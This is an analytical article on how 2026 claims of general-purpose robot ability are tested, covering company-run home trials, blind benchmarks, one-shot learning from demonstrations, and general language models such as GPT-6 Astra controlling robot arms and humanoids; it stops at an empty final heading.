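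### Sunday's "Solve"

Tony Zhao, chief executive of the Californian start-up Sunday Robotics, complained that every demonstration uses a different robot, setting and object, so that people are making "apples-to-oranges comparisons", News Anyway reported. Sunday, whose wheeled robot Memo folds laundry, suggests in its *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) that developers report a skill as a "Solve", defined as "reliable performance across a declared scope, at a stated adaptation cost". Performance includes quality and speed as well as success. The scope is the range of places, objects and starting conditions that the claim covers, and the adaptation cost is the extra data, training or human help that each new deployment needs.

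This would be a real improvement on videos. To call the dishwasher task a Solve, Figure would have had to say how often the robot succeeded, in which kitchens, and how much preparation each kitchen took. Figure has since published success rates for a later model, Helix 2.5. Sunday's first Solve is laundry folding. Its robot succeeded in 99.1% of 785 attempts in homes that were new to it. Sunday says it fixed the scope and grading rules in advance, had a second annotator review every grade, and put all the videos online.

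But Sunday chose the scope and employed the graders. It left out socks and underwear because people pair or sort them instead of folding them. That is a fair reason, but it means Memo's score doesn't cover a whole basket of laundry. An attempt also includes any retries the robot makes by itself, which is fair because a customer would count the same way and Sunday also reports the time (a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment). Some of the samples are tiny. Memo folded all seven sleeveless tops, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 59%. Sunday also breaks its results down by garment, by the robot's position and even by the colour of the bed sheet, but not by home. That matters because seven failures spread across many homes would be a minor nuisance, while seven in one home would mean the robot doesn't work for that family.

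The standard has two gaps. It sets no pass mark for "reliable", so a company can decide what counts. And the adaptation cost covers only each new deployment, not the work of teaching the skill. A robot that needed six months of training for every chore could still claim zero adaptation cost in every home. One Solve is therefore evidence that a robot can handle new places and objects, but little evidence that it can do many different tasks. Memo is also learning to vacuum and make coffee, but Sunday has not yet tested either skill against its own standard. A long list of Solves by the same model, each requiring less work to add than the last, would be much better evidence.

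### Held-out tasks and blind comparisons

If an outsider chooses the tasks, companies can't pick the ones that suit them. The roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of "Olympic" chores that he thought robots would soon be able to do, and companies beat the challenge within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. But developers can train for tasks on a public list. Physical Intelligence collected data specifically for these tasks (under nine hours for most of them) and succeeded about 52% of the time, as Rivière and Denain report. This shows how little data a company needs to add a skill, but it isn't evidence that the robot could already do tasks it hadn't been trained on.

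A stricter test keeps some tasks out of the training data. *RoboDojo* (2026) includes eight such tasks, but the skills they need do appear in training in other situations. For example, the robot has practised grasping but now has to grasp something new. A good score shows that the robot can recombine skills it already has, but not that it can acquire a new one.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) had evaluators at seven universities make up the tasks instead of using a fixed list. A central server assigned each evaluator two models without revealing which they were. The evaluator arranged a scene, wrote an instruction, ran both models from closely matched starting conditions and recorded which did better. Developers can't train for a task that somebody invents on the day, and evaluators find it hard to favour a model they can't identify. However, a model may look good because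 it happened to get easy tasks.

RoboColosseum uses the same kind of blind comparison on a much larger scale and corrects for difficulty. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, operators ran 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. The ranking assumes that the chance of success depends on the gap between a model's ability $\theta$ and a task's difficulty $\beta$:

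$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Nguyen and colleagues estimate both quantities from all the results together, starting from the evaluators' ratings of difficulty. If both models in a pair fail, the task was probably hard, so the failure counts little against either model.

Even a good ranking doesn't show whether the robots are useful. MolmoAct2 had the best relative score of the five robot models in every category of task, but it completed only 6% to 13% of the tasks, and no system did better than 13% in any category. Several people who created the benchmark also built MolmoAct2, which is a good reason for the blinding. The rankings were also more reliable for some robots than for others. Nguyen and colleagues divided the sites at random into two halves and ranked the models separately in each. The two rankings agreed on about 85% of pairs for two of the robots,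 but on only 59% for a cheap arm called the SO-101, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Progress scores can also mislead readers who take them for success rates, because a robot gets partial credit for an unfinished task. In the part of RoboColosseum that allows training on each task, MolmoAct2 scored 80% for progress at closing a laptop. It nearly closed the lid in 24 of 25 trials but finished the job in only seven, a success rate of 28%. On a Unitree humanoid, the five models averaged between 13% and 23% for progress, and none completed any task. Progress scores are still useful to researchers, who can see which model came closer when all of them fail.

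This part of the benchmark also doesn't measure generality, because operators recorded the 100 demonstrations of each task on the same robot and in the same place as the test. On one robot arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five models when tested without training on such demonstrations and first when tested with it. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, and the two tests used different tasks, but a high score after such training is clearly no substitute for a test without it.

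### What would count

These results would count for generality:

- One model, unchanged since before the test, completes most of the ordinary chores that outside evaluators invent for it, in dozens of places it has never seen.
- It does about as well in strangers' homes as in its developer's own rooms, and the developer publishes every attempt, home by home.
- It picks up an unrelated chore from an instruction or a single demonstration.
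- It still finishes nearly as often when somebody moves the objects halfway through.

These would count against it:

- Success falls sharply when only the room, the objects or the wording of the request changes.
- Every new chore takes another hundred demonstrations.
- The robot reaches its success rate only with a remote operator's help or with objects chosen to suit its gripper.

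## Robots trained on physical data, tested in unfamiliar places

In the summer of 2026, four American companies published results that show much more than a dishwasher video does. Figure and Sunday tested robots in homes the robots had never entered. Generalist and Skild showed their robots a task once and had them attempt it immediately. Each company designed its own test and graded its own robots.

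### Three chores in thirty homes

Adcock (2026), who runs Figure, announced on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test Helix 2.5, the successor to the dishwasher model. The robot had three chores. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the scoring rules, which Figure fixed in advance:

- To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute per toy.
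- To fold towels, it had to bring the four corners of each within about an inch of each other, in at most three minutes per towel.
- To make a bed, it had to get the pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and leave the cover smooth, with a minute for each pillow and each side.

A trial counted as a failure if the robot didn't finish the chore or a person stepped in for safety. Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 61%. The real uncertainty is larger because the trials were not independent, with about 14 taking place in each home.

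The robot scores lower when graded on whole chores than it would if graded on each step. If its success rate at tidying rooms matched the 56% average, it must have handled about 96% of the individual toys correctly.

The homes, furniture, toys, towels and bedding were all new to the robot, but 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* stresses that Figure had already trained it for all three chores, using data from other places. For each chore, Figure used one version of the same base model and did not adjust it between homes. The test therefore covers new places and objects thoroughly, but it does not cover new tasks.

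Adcock also posted four hours of footage. That averages 34 seconds for each of the 420 trials, hardly enough time to pick up 13 toys, so the footage is either sped up or incomplete. It is still far more than companies usually release.

### What the 9% means

Figure compared this result with a second model that succeeded only 9% of the time (Леви gives 8.3%). The two models had the same architecture, training settings and chore data, and the evaluation was blind. The only difference was that the weaker model started from random numbers, while Helix 2.5 had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people going about their daily lives. The gap therefore measures what training on Index contributed.

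The comparison doesn't show that Index is a better starting point than a vision-language model, which is what most robot models, including Helix 02, start from. It tested Index against a model that started from random numbers, which is a weak baseline. It also doesn't separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount of training, since one model had trained on much more data.

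Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 model trained on data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much chore data, even though it was tested in homes that weren't in its training data. This comparison is more practical, but the two models differ in several ways, so it doesn't show which change mattered.

爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that none of the test chores makes up more than 1.90% of Index. The article is too generous in describing the robot as working almost from nothing. Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or 50,400 hours a day, and 1.9% of one day's video is about 960 hours. Someone who spends three minutes a day making a bed would need more than 50 years to get that much practice.

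An experiment by Sunday fills in something that Figure's comparison leaves open. A model with no pretraining might fail in strange homes because it never learned the chore properly, or because it learned the chore in one place and couldn't transfer it. Sunday gave models with different amounts of pretraining the same further training on folding, then tested each in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, with 50 trials behind each figure:

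| Share of pretraining data | Success in familiar conditions | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

With 50 trials, the differences in the bottom rows are too small to mean much, but the difference in the top row is large. Without pretraining, the robot could fold well where it had been trained but not elsewhere. Pretraining on web data had helped RT-2 in a similar way. Three teams have now found large gains from pretraining, each with a different kind of data. Together, their results are better evidence that robot models can learn to cope with new places than any single score would be.

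More data may help further. Figure trained four models on increasing portions of Index, the largest eight times the size of the smallest, and found that the error in predicting the robot's next action fell smoothly each time the data doubled. It could forecast the largest model's error almost exactly from the smaller models. Lower prediction error does not necessarily mean that a robot will make more beds successfully, but Sunday found that prediction error and success were closely related for folding.

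Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics has not been solved. According to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), others in the industry say the model doesn't generalise at all. The 237 successes make that hard to believe for new homes and new towels, but the critics could easily be right about new chores, because Figure tested only chores it had trained for.

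### One chore at 99%

Sunday's robot Memo, running the ACT-2 model, folded 778 of 785 garments in unfamiliar homes. The usual comparison with Figure's result, 99% against 56%, exaggerates the difference because Sunday counted single garments while Figure counted whole chores. At the same success rate per garment, Memo would have folded every garment in about 84% of 20-garment baskets. Sunday's grading was also looser in one respect. It deducted a star for misaligned edges only when they differed by more than two inches, and a fold that lost a star still counted as a success.

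Even so, Memo is much closer to a useful product. Laundry had a reputation as a particularly hard chore for robots because cloth crumples differently every time, and Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?* judged that people were still better at it than machines. Memo's owner could leave it alone with a basket and refold the odd shirt afterwards, whereas a robot that fails at 44% of its chores needs somebody to check every room.

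Sunday argues that a robot which does everything at 60% reliability may be less useful than one which does fewer valuable tasks dependably. This is a sensible business plan, but one excellent skill is weak evidence of generality. Sunday does have some evidence that its next skill will be easier to teach. It trained four copies of its model, each on one demonstration of a different folding technique, and each copy then used its technique on a garment it hadn't seen during that training. But the test covered four ways of folding a single garment, and the model already knew how to fold.

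Generalist's models show the same trade-off within one company. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reported in April that GEN-1 had reached what Generalist calls "production-level success rates". GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each task. Four months later its successor, GEN-1.5, learned tasks from a few seconds of data but succeeded much less often.

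### Showing a robot once

To teach a robot a new task, developers have normally collected demonstrations and trained the robot's model on them, which changes its parameters. GPT-3 could do many text tasks without this step. If a user typed three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, GPT-3 would usually continue with the French for the fourth. It used the examples as part of the text it was continuing, and its parameters did not change. Researchers call this in-context learning.

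For a robot the difference looks like this:

$$\text{further training: } a_t = \pi_{\theta'}(o_t) \qquad\qquad \text{in context: } a_t = \pi_{\theta}(o_t, D)$$

Here $a_t$ is the robot's action at time *t*, $o_t$ is its sensor readings, and $\pi$ is the model. Further training changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, while in-context learning keeps $\theta$ and adds a demonstration *D* to the input.

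Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model with 30 seconds of memory. A person performs a task once with a pair of handheld grippers that record images and movements. This recording, which lasts 3 to 12 seconds, goes into the model's memory, and the rest of the memory holds what the robot is seeing now. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a zip, twisting the lid off a jar or taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Generalist doesn't say how many trials it ran per task.

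GEN-1.5 does resemble GPT-3. Generalist had not trained it to learn from demonstrations in its memory, just as OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to continue text. Its scores are also in the same range as GPT-3's, which by Generalist's account averaged roughly 45% with one example. But GPT-3 reached about 65% with around 100 examples in the prompt, and GEN-1.5 has no room for that many. It reached 83% only after Generalist briefly trained it on five minutes of demonstrations per task.

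It's also unclear how new the ten tasks were. Generalist says it didn't build them into the training data, but it also chose them without regard to what that data contained, so the data may have included similar tasks. The company describes the process as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows". Ten rounds of training change the parameters by less than 0.15%, which fits that description.

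The robot's improvisation is harder to explain as recall of a trained skill. After brief training on sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, the robot was given a dustpan instead, and it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. As far as Generalist knows, the training data included no examples of a dustpan being used this way. The company admits that the tasks are simple and that skills learned in context are more brittle than trained ones. humanoid.guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* notes that the announcement came with no independent validation.

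Skild's S1 attempts much longer tasks. "You just add a video of a human doing something in the prompt," Pathak told Wessling (2026), in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* reports that the robot potted a plant, cooked pancakes, made pour-over coffee and assembled a kit after one video of each, although none of these tasks had appeared in its training. The tasks take up to ten minutes and dozens of steps. The robot was working on the plant within 11 minutes of Skild starting to record the human demonstration. Unlike Generalist, Skild trained its model specifically to follow demonstrations, so its success is weaker evidence of what emerges from physical data alone.

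S1's headline score on unfamiliar tasks, 66% against 9%, comes from comparing two models that Skild trained on the same 100,000 hours of data with the same computing power. S1 took its instructions as a video, and the other model took them as a sentence. The gap therefore measures the value of the video prompt, and some of the gap exists because ten minutes of video contain far more instruction than "pot the plant". With only 1,000 hours of training data, the model that received sentences did better on familiar tasks, by 53% to 43%.

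The 66% is an average per step, and after each failure a person fixed the problem so that the robot could attempt the remaining steps. Under Figure's rules, most runs that needed this help would have counted as failures. Practice also still works better than watching, as the model that takes instructions as sentences reached 86% with 2,000 demonstrations of a new task.

### Physical Intelligence and a test by outsiders

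Physical Intelligence's π0.7, a later model in the line that began with π0, also takes more than a written instruction as input. A second network generates an image of how the scene should look after the next stage of the task, and the robot model receives it along with the instruction. Each training recording is also labeled for quality and length, so the operator can ask for a good, quick performance at run time. In principle, this lets the company train on clumsy demonstrations without the robot copying their clumsiness. Physical Intelligence says π0.7 can do dexterous work on several kinds of robot without further training for each task. By contrast, the company's win in Holson's chore contest, reported in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, came after training on the tasks.

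Outside evaluators have also tested Physical Intelligence's π0.5, in RoboColosseum, where no model completed more than 13% of the tasks in any category. Helix 2.5, ACT-2, GEN-1.5 and S1 did not take part. They may be much better models, but a large part of the difference between 13% and 56% or 99% probably comes from who picked the tasks and whether the robot had practised them. Gulf News points out that nobody has independently peer-reviewed Figure's numbers, and Sunday's can be checked only against videos that Sunday put online. Until outsiders test these models the same way, the numbers are best read as results under favourable conditions.

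### A hundred thousand years of reading

Whether robot models can keep improving as language models did depends largely on data. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known case for pessimism in *Science Robotics* in 2025. He calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and nobody has robot data on that scale.

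The training sets mentioned so far are tiny by this measure. π0's 10,000 hours come to a little over one year, and the 100,000 hours in Skild's comparison to about 11. Index grows by 35 minutes of video a second, or 2,100 years of video per year. At that rate it would reach Goldberg's figure in about 48 years, or in under five if Figure made it grow ten times as fast. The comparison is crude, because an hour of video of someone washing up contains less new information than an hour of reading, but a robot that makes beds also doesn't need some of the knowledge found in text, such as history.

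Companies have four main ways to get more data, and Skild rates them like this:

| Source | Similarity to the robot | Variety | Ease of collecting more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robots | High | Low | Low |
| Handheld grippers | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Video from a person's viewpoint | Low | High | High |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High |

Human video is the cheapest source because people will film their own chores. Over 86,000 people take part in Figure's programme each week, according to Леви, averaging about four hours of video each. But a video doesn't record which commands a robot's motors would need, and a human hand differs from a robot's gripper. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, a robot learned from human video alone to walk through cluttered homes on request. Helix 2.5 extended this from walking to handling objects, though it still needed separate data for each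 chore. Researchers who added human video to robot models' training found that it helped most when the models had already trained on varied tasks, scenes and robots, so video may not entirely replace robot data.

Wearable and handheld devices narrow the difference between hand and gripper. Sunday has people do chores in gloves built to match Memo's hands, and eWeek's *Meet Memo, the Robot That Does Real Chores* (2025) puts the training data at 10 million household routines. ACT-2 is the strongest result for this approach. It also suggests that years of data are the wrong measure. A model that Sunday pretrained on a carefully selected eighth of its data succeeded 75.6% of the time, compared with 64.1% for one pretrained on a random half. If selection matters that much, robots may need far less than 100,000 years of data.

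Simulation has worked best for balance and walking. Figure trained Helix 02's balance controller on more than 1,000 hours of human motion and on practice in simulation. The controller replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code. NVIDIA says Skild used simulation and synthetic data to help build S1. But GEN-1.5 learned without simulated data, so simulation is not essential for learning short tasks with the hands. The model could still follow a demonstration recorded in a simulator, which would spare users from setting up the real objects.

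Goldberg proposes making robots useful through conventional engineering, selling them, and collecting data while they work. Skild AI calls this a "data flywheel", because better software sells more robots and more robots produce more data. The 2026 results provide little evidence about whether this works, because Figure and Sunday pretrained on recordings of people, not of robots at work. Also, a factory robot that places the same part all year produces nearly identical recordings.

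Robots probably need less data than Goldberg's figure to do known chores in new homes, since Sunday managed this for laundry with a small fraction of that amount. It is unclear whether new chores require that much data. S1 gets a third of its steps wrong after 100,000 hours, but its score was still rising as Skild added data.

### Touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that more video won't teach robots to use their hands well because video doesn't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman strikes a match in a few seconds, then fumbles for several times as long once her fingertips are numbed, although she can see just as well as before. Speech recognition could learn from recordings because they contained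 the sound, he argues, but nobody has comparable recordings of what hands feel.

Folding is a weak test of this argument because cloth doesn't break when a robot grips it too hard, and Sunday's rubric allows errors of an inch or two. Toys and pillows also tolerate imprecise handling. GEN-1.5's tasks with jars and zips are better evidence against Brooks, because they require a firm grip and careful force, and a robot with simple grippers learned them from a few seconds of demonstration. But GEN-1.5 failed about four times in ten across its tasks, and touch may be part of the reason.

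Figure has responded by adding touch sensors to the hands of its Figure 03 robot, which also has cameras in its palms. Figure says the sensors and cameras allow Helix 02 to pick out single pills, which its earlier robots couldn't do. This supports Brooks's view that robots need touch but casts doubt on his pessimism, because Figure got the skill with sensors it can already build. Pathak also co-wrote a 2026 paper with Steven Oh and colleagues on how sensing outside forces improves what cheap robot arms learn. However, Figure 03 may not need to feel a pill that its palm cameras can see between its fingers. Figure could test this by running the same model on the same pills with the touch sensors switched off.

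The harder problem for Figure is that Index consists of video. If fine handwork depends on touch, thousands of hours of video a day will teach a robot where to put its fingers but very little about how hard to press.

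## General language models put in control of robots

Figure, Sunday, Generalist and Skild trained their models to move robots. OpenAI and Anthropic trained theirs mainly to write, program and use computers, and in 2026 several groups tested how well those models could control robots. The results bear on two of the claims. If a language model can work a robot arm that nobody trained it to use, its abilities go beyond what its developer set out to teach, which is some evidence of generality. This ability would also help robotics because, as the MIT professor Phillip Isola argues in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), the model could potentially use every robot with an internet connection, with no new onboard hardware.

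The main test case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. In the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims the lead in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, but not in robotics. OpenAI has robotics staff, so Astra's training may have included some robot data. But people have since used it to slice cucumbers and drive a car in a parking lot, and according to Understanding Robots, some of the tasks it has managed were almost certainly not in its training data.

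### Eleven successes in 200 trials

Two months before Astra, general models were very bad at this. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of them for Anthropic, partly on LIBERO, a standard set of 40 simulated kitchen tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a plate on the stove. After every movement, the model received images of the scene and readings from the gripper's force sensors, and it replied with seven numbers that moved the gripper, which is roughly what a VLA does. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of 200 trials (5.5%), and many of the others never succeeded. The specialised model MolmoAct succeeds 86% of the time, according to Understanding Robots.

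The comparison puts the language models at a disadvantage because MolmoAct had already been trained on the LIBERO tasks. When Berman and colleagues created three new tasks in LIBERO's scenes, MolmoAct couldn't complete any of them. Its 86% therefore reflects training on the original tasks as well as skill. Even so, a language model that fails 19 times in 20 is not useful for controlling a robot.

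Much of the models' difficulty seems to have been in judging where objects were. Berman and colleagues gave them a cursor, a small red X that a model could move around the gripper's camera image to find out which object lay under it and how far away that object was. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects, which contain similar information in a more diffuse form, made little difference. More time to reason made no major difference to the Claude models either. The cursor supplied distances that the models would otherwise have had to estimate. Simulator software can look up these distances exactly, but a real robot would need a good depth sensor to measure them.

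The researchers also let the models supervise MolmoAct, which proposed each movement for the language model to accept, change or replace. Every language model did far better this way than alone, but substantially worse than MolmoAct did without a supervisor. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overruled MolmoAct too often. On the three new tasks, where MolmoAct's advice was bad, Mythos Preview was the only supervisor that solved a significant share, though each model had only 36 trials.

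Robots with legs were harder to control. Balancing in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models needed 2.5 to 5 seconds for each one. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation while a model chose each command, but even then no model got a humanoid off the floor. The models did better when they could write a program and let it run. Several wrote controllers that balanced a simulated four-legged robot for nearly two seconds.

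In 2025 Anthropic had two teams of employees try to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, and the team with Claude's help got further. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported that a newer version of Claude, Opus 4.7, programmed the dog by itself about 20 times faster than the best human team, although it struggled to move the ball precisely.

Models controlling a physical robot dog failed mostly by misjudging the space around it. No model completed a loop of the office corridors. Opus 4.6, which had a crosshair on its camera image, located a small trash can to the left of the crosshair and treated it as out of the way. The dog walked into the can, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast, from Musk's company xAI, sent the dog charging at a glass door that reflected its target.

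### From 5% to 95%

The clearest evidence of what changed with Astra comes from Robocurve, a company that tests AI on real robots. Its founders describe it as a public benefit corporation whose work is open-source, in a launch notice on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator. In one Robocurve task, which requires a model to put a block in a bowl, Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95%, according to Understanding Robots.

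The comparison of 5% with 95% leaves out Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's leading model when Astra came out. Berliner Zeitung reports that Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with a pair of arms and Claude Fable 5.1 in eight. The gap between rival models available that month was therefore 40% against 95%, which is smaller but still much too large to put down to luck.

Astra did far worse when the task needed precision. It succeeded in only two of 20 attempts to fit a tight puzzle piece, which has to be placed much more accurately than a block in a bowl. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

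Astra's scores on RoboDojo have the same pattern. It briefly led the simulated part of that benchmark, ahead of π0.5 and MolmoAct2. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that some of the 42 tasks need only basic movements plus some "book smarts". In one, the robot has to arrange number tiles to form the largest possible number. Astra did very well on these tasks. It struggled with others, such as inserting tubes into a rack, where the best robot models were stronger, and it might not have come first if the benchmark had included a couple more like that. The ranking is decent evidence that Astra applies its general knowledge when controlling a robot, but it doesn't show that Astra controls a robot's movements better than a robot model does.

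### Five skills in a strange kitchen

HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech, leaves precise movement to other software. Berliner Zeitung describes how it worked on a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, in a kitchen new to the robot.

The researchers first told the robot, in effect, that it was a kitchen robot and should explore the room. Astra chose where to look while cameras and a laser scanner measured the surroundings. The AI used these measurements to build a copy of the kitchen in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's simulation software. The copy served as the robot's memory, so the robot could go back to a carton that had long been out of view.

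Astra called one of five skills, such as grasping or opening a drawer, and specified what to use it on and where. A gaming laptop then calculated the arm's movements. If the hand closed on nothing, the robot tried another grip or stood somewhere else. If that failed too, the robot reported the problem to Astra, which made a new plan.

| Stage | What Astra did | What the supplied equipment and software did |
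|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Chose where to look | Measured the room |
| Remembering | Built the copy from the measurements | Ran the simulation that held the copy |
| Acting | Chose the skill, the object and the place | Computed the arm's movements |

In one task, the robot gathered bags of coffee on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled milk and juice cartons. In the other, a person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to fetch it and get rid of a bad carton on the way. Nobody told the robot where the pills were. It found the correct drawer in its stored images, opened it with its right hand, gave the person the pills, and disposed of the carton with its left hand.

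HomeBody descends from SayCan, in which a language model also chose from a set of skills. Unlike SayCan's robot, which was given its five locations in advance, HomeBody found its own way around. It also has no trained robot model between the language model and the motors, and its developers say it needed no training data from the new kitchen.

So the place was new to the robot, and Astra deserves the credit for the search and the planning. It deserves much less for the handling, because the developers supplied the five skills and the software that turned them into movement. They have shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, which is too little to establish how often the system works or whether it would work in other kitchens. Most of the videos are also sped up, in places 14 times. The robot stands still between actions while Astra works in the cloud, and the robot's finger motors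 overheat during long use.

### The piano and the washing machine

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, has run broader tests. In October it previewed a benchmark with physical robot arms in its lab, where the models spent about half an hour on a task that a person does in 20 seconds. On 25 November it added a simulated benchmark, AA-Robotics-Sim, in which a language model controls a G1 humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks.

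The model writes code to direct the robot, and a separate controller keeps the robot balanced. For each task, the model gets five practice episodes and keeps only the notes and code it wrote during them. It then attempts the same task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The score therefore measures how well a model learns a task from a little practice and applies what it learned in new scenes.

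GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, came first with 71.0 points out of 100, according to Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. The points include partial credit. It completed 61 of its 100 trials, which is the better figure to compare with success rates elsewhere. For three families of models, the benchmark also covers an older version:

| Model family | Older version | Newer version |
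|---|---|---|
| GPT Astra | 46.1 (GPT-6) | 71.0 (GPT-6.2) |
| Claude Fable | 29.1 (5.1) | 57.5 (5.2) |
| GPT Sol | 33.1 (GPT-6.1) | 53.7 (GPT-6.2) |

Minor updates to models from both OpenAI and Anthropic brought gains of 21 to 28 points, which are large for updates of that size. Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 scored between 45 and 49.

GPT-6.2 Astra's successes were concentrated in four of the ten tasks. All nine models got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, and Astra also did so on tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor. If full marks means ten successes in ten trials, Astra completed all 40 trials on those four tasks and 21 of 60 on the other six. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models together put five dishes in the rack.

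The common problem was grasping. Whenever a model managed to put a box on a shelf, it had pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. In a separate experiment, seven models broke a dish at least once, although the instructions said it was fragile.

Other recent benchmarks string many actions together. LADDER, by Nvidia and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, includes sequences of eight to ten. Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform* reports that even the best models complete only about a third of these. If failures are independent and the robot can't recover from them, this implies a success rate per action of

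$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{1/8} \approx 0.87 \quad\text{to}\quad \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{1/10} \approx 0.90$$

One of the leading robot models did worse. It could move a single object but almost never completed five or more actions in a row. General models seem to be better at keeping track of a long job, even if they are clumsier at parts of it.

Robots' Last Exam, whose first results came out on 28 November, is harder. It has 16 complete jobs set in places such as a café, a warehouse and a laboratory. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that nine models tried the jobs with two robot setups. With free-floating grippers and a movable camera, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. With a simulated two-armed robot, whose joints limited how it could move, no model completed any. The models did much better on short, separate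 tasks with everything set up in advance, where Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80. Fable beat Astra on this test but clearly lost to it on the Artificial Analysis benchmark, so neither result is a general ranking of the models' ability with robots.

### Who gets the credit for a better harness

All these scores depend on both the model and the harness, and changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model. In Robocurve's November comparison, the same model scored 66% with one harness and 97% with another.

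Laurente-Ticong describes how Robocurve changed the controls for a task in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. With the original controls, the arms kept waiting for Astra's next response. Robocurve then added tools, developed through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, that let Astra adjust the speed of a movement and send several commands at once. The limit on calls to the model stayed the same.

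| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median completion time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of AI processing per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Ten trials each is a small test. If the controls made no difference to success, a split as uneven as this one would still turn up about 3% of the time. The savings in time and money are harder to dismiss. Failed attempts also cost money, so the fair measure is the cost of each success:

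$$\frac{\$164.34}{0.5} = \$328.68 \qquad\text{against}\qquad \frac{\$12.72}{1.0} = \$12.72$$

The new controls made a success about 26 times cheaper with no change to the model.

A language model wrote the software that produced this gain. If Astra can write its own controls, then writing them is one of its abilities, and it deserves credit for the gain, just as a carpenter who builds a jig to cut wood faster gets credit for the faster cutting. On this view, the original result of 5 out of 10 was an underestimate, because Robocurve had tested Astra with a handicap that Astra was able to remove.

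That is a bit too generous. Robocurve introduced the tools, so people probably helped decide what needed fixing and when the fix was good enough. Controls that suit bottles may also work only for bottles, in which case somebody has to repeat the process for the next job.

What a tool does also matters. Robocurve's tools removed a delay, but Astra still had to find the bottles and stand them up. Anthropic's cursor supplied distances that the models couldn't judge, and HomeBody's software carried out the movements. A model that scores well only with that much help may be part of a useful robot, but its score is weaker evidence that the model itself understands the physical world.

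Researchers from Nvidia and three American universities tested how much human help models need when they control robots by writing programs. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*, none of twelve leading models matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt, and even the best failed without human-designed building blocks. Methods such as giving the models more computation per task closed the gap.

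In *Robotics Harness Optimization*, Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues have a coding agent write and rewrite a robot's control code in simulation until the code solves the task. The finished code reached 70% without human demonstrations or further corrections by a language model. People still have to supply the simulator and a way to check whether the task is done.

It is easiest to tell how much of a robot's success is due to the model in the Artificial Analysis benchmark, because each model writes its own code during practice and takes only that code and its notes into the test. Apart from the balancing, the 61 successes are Astra's own work. This distinction doesn't matter to a factory owner, since the robot is just as useful whoever wrote its controls.

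### Minutes and dollars

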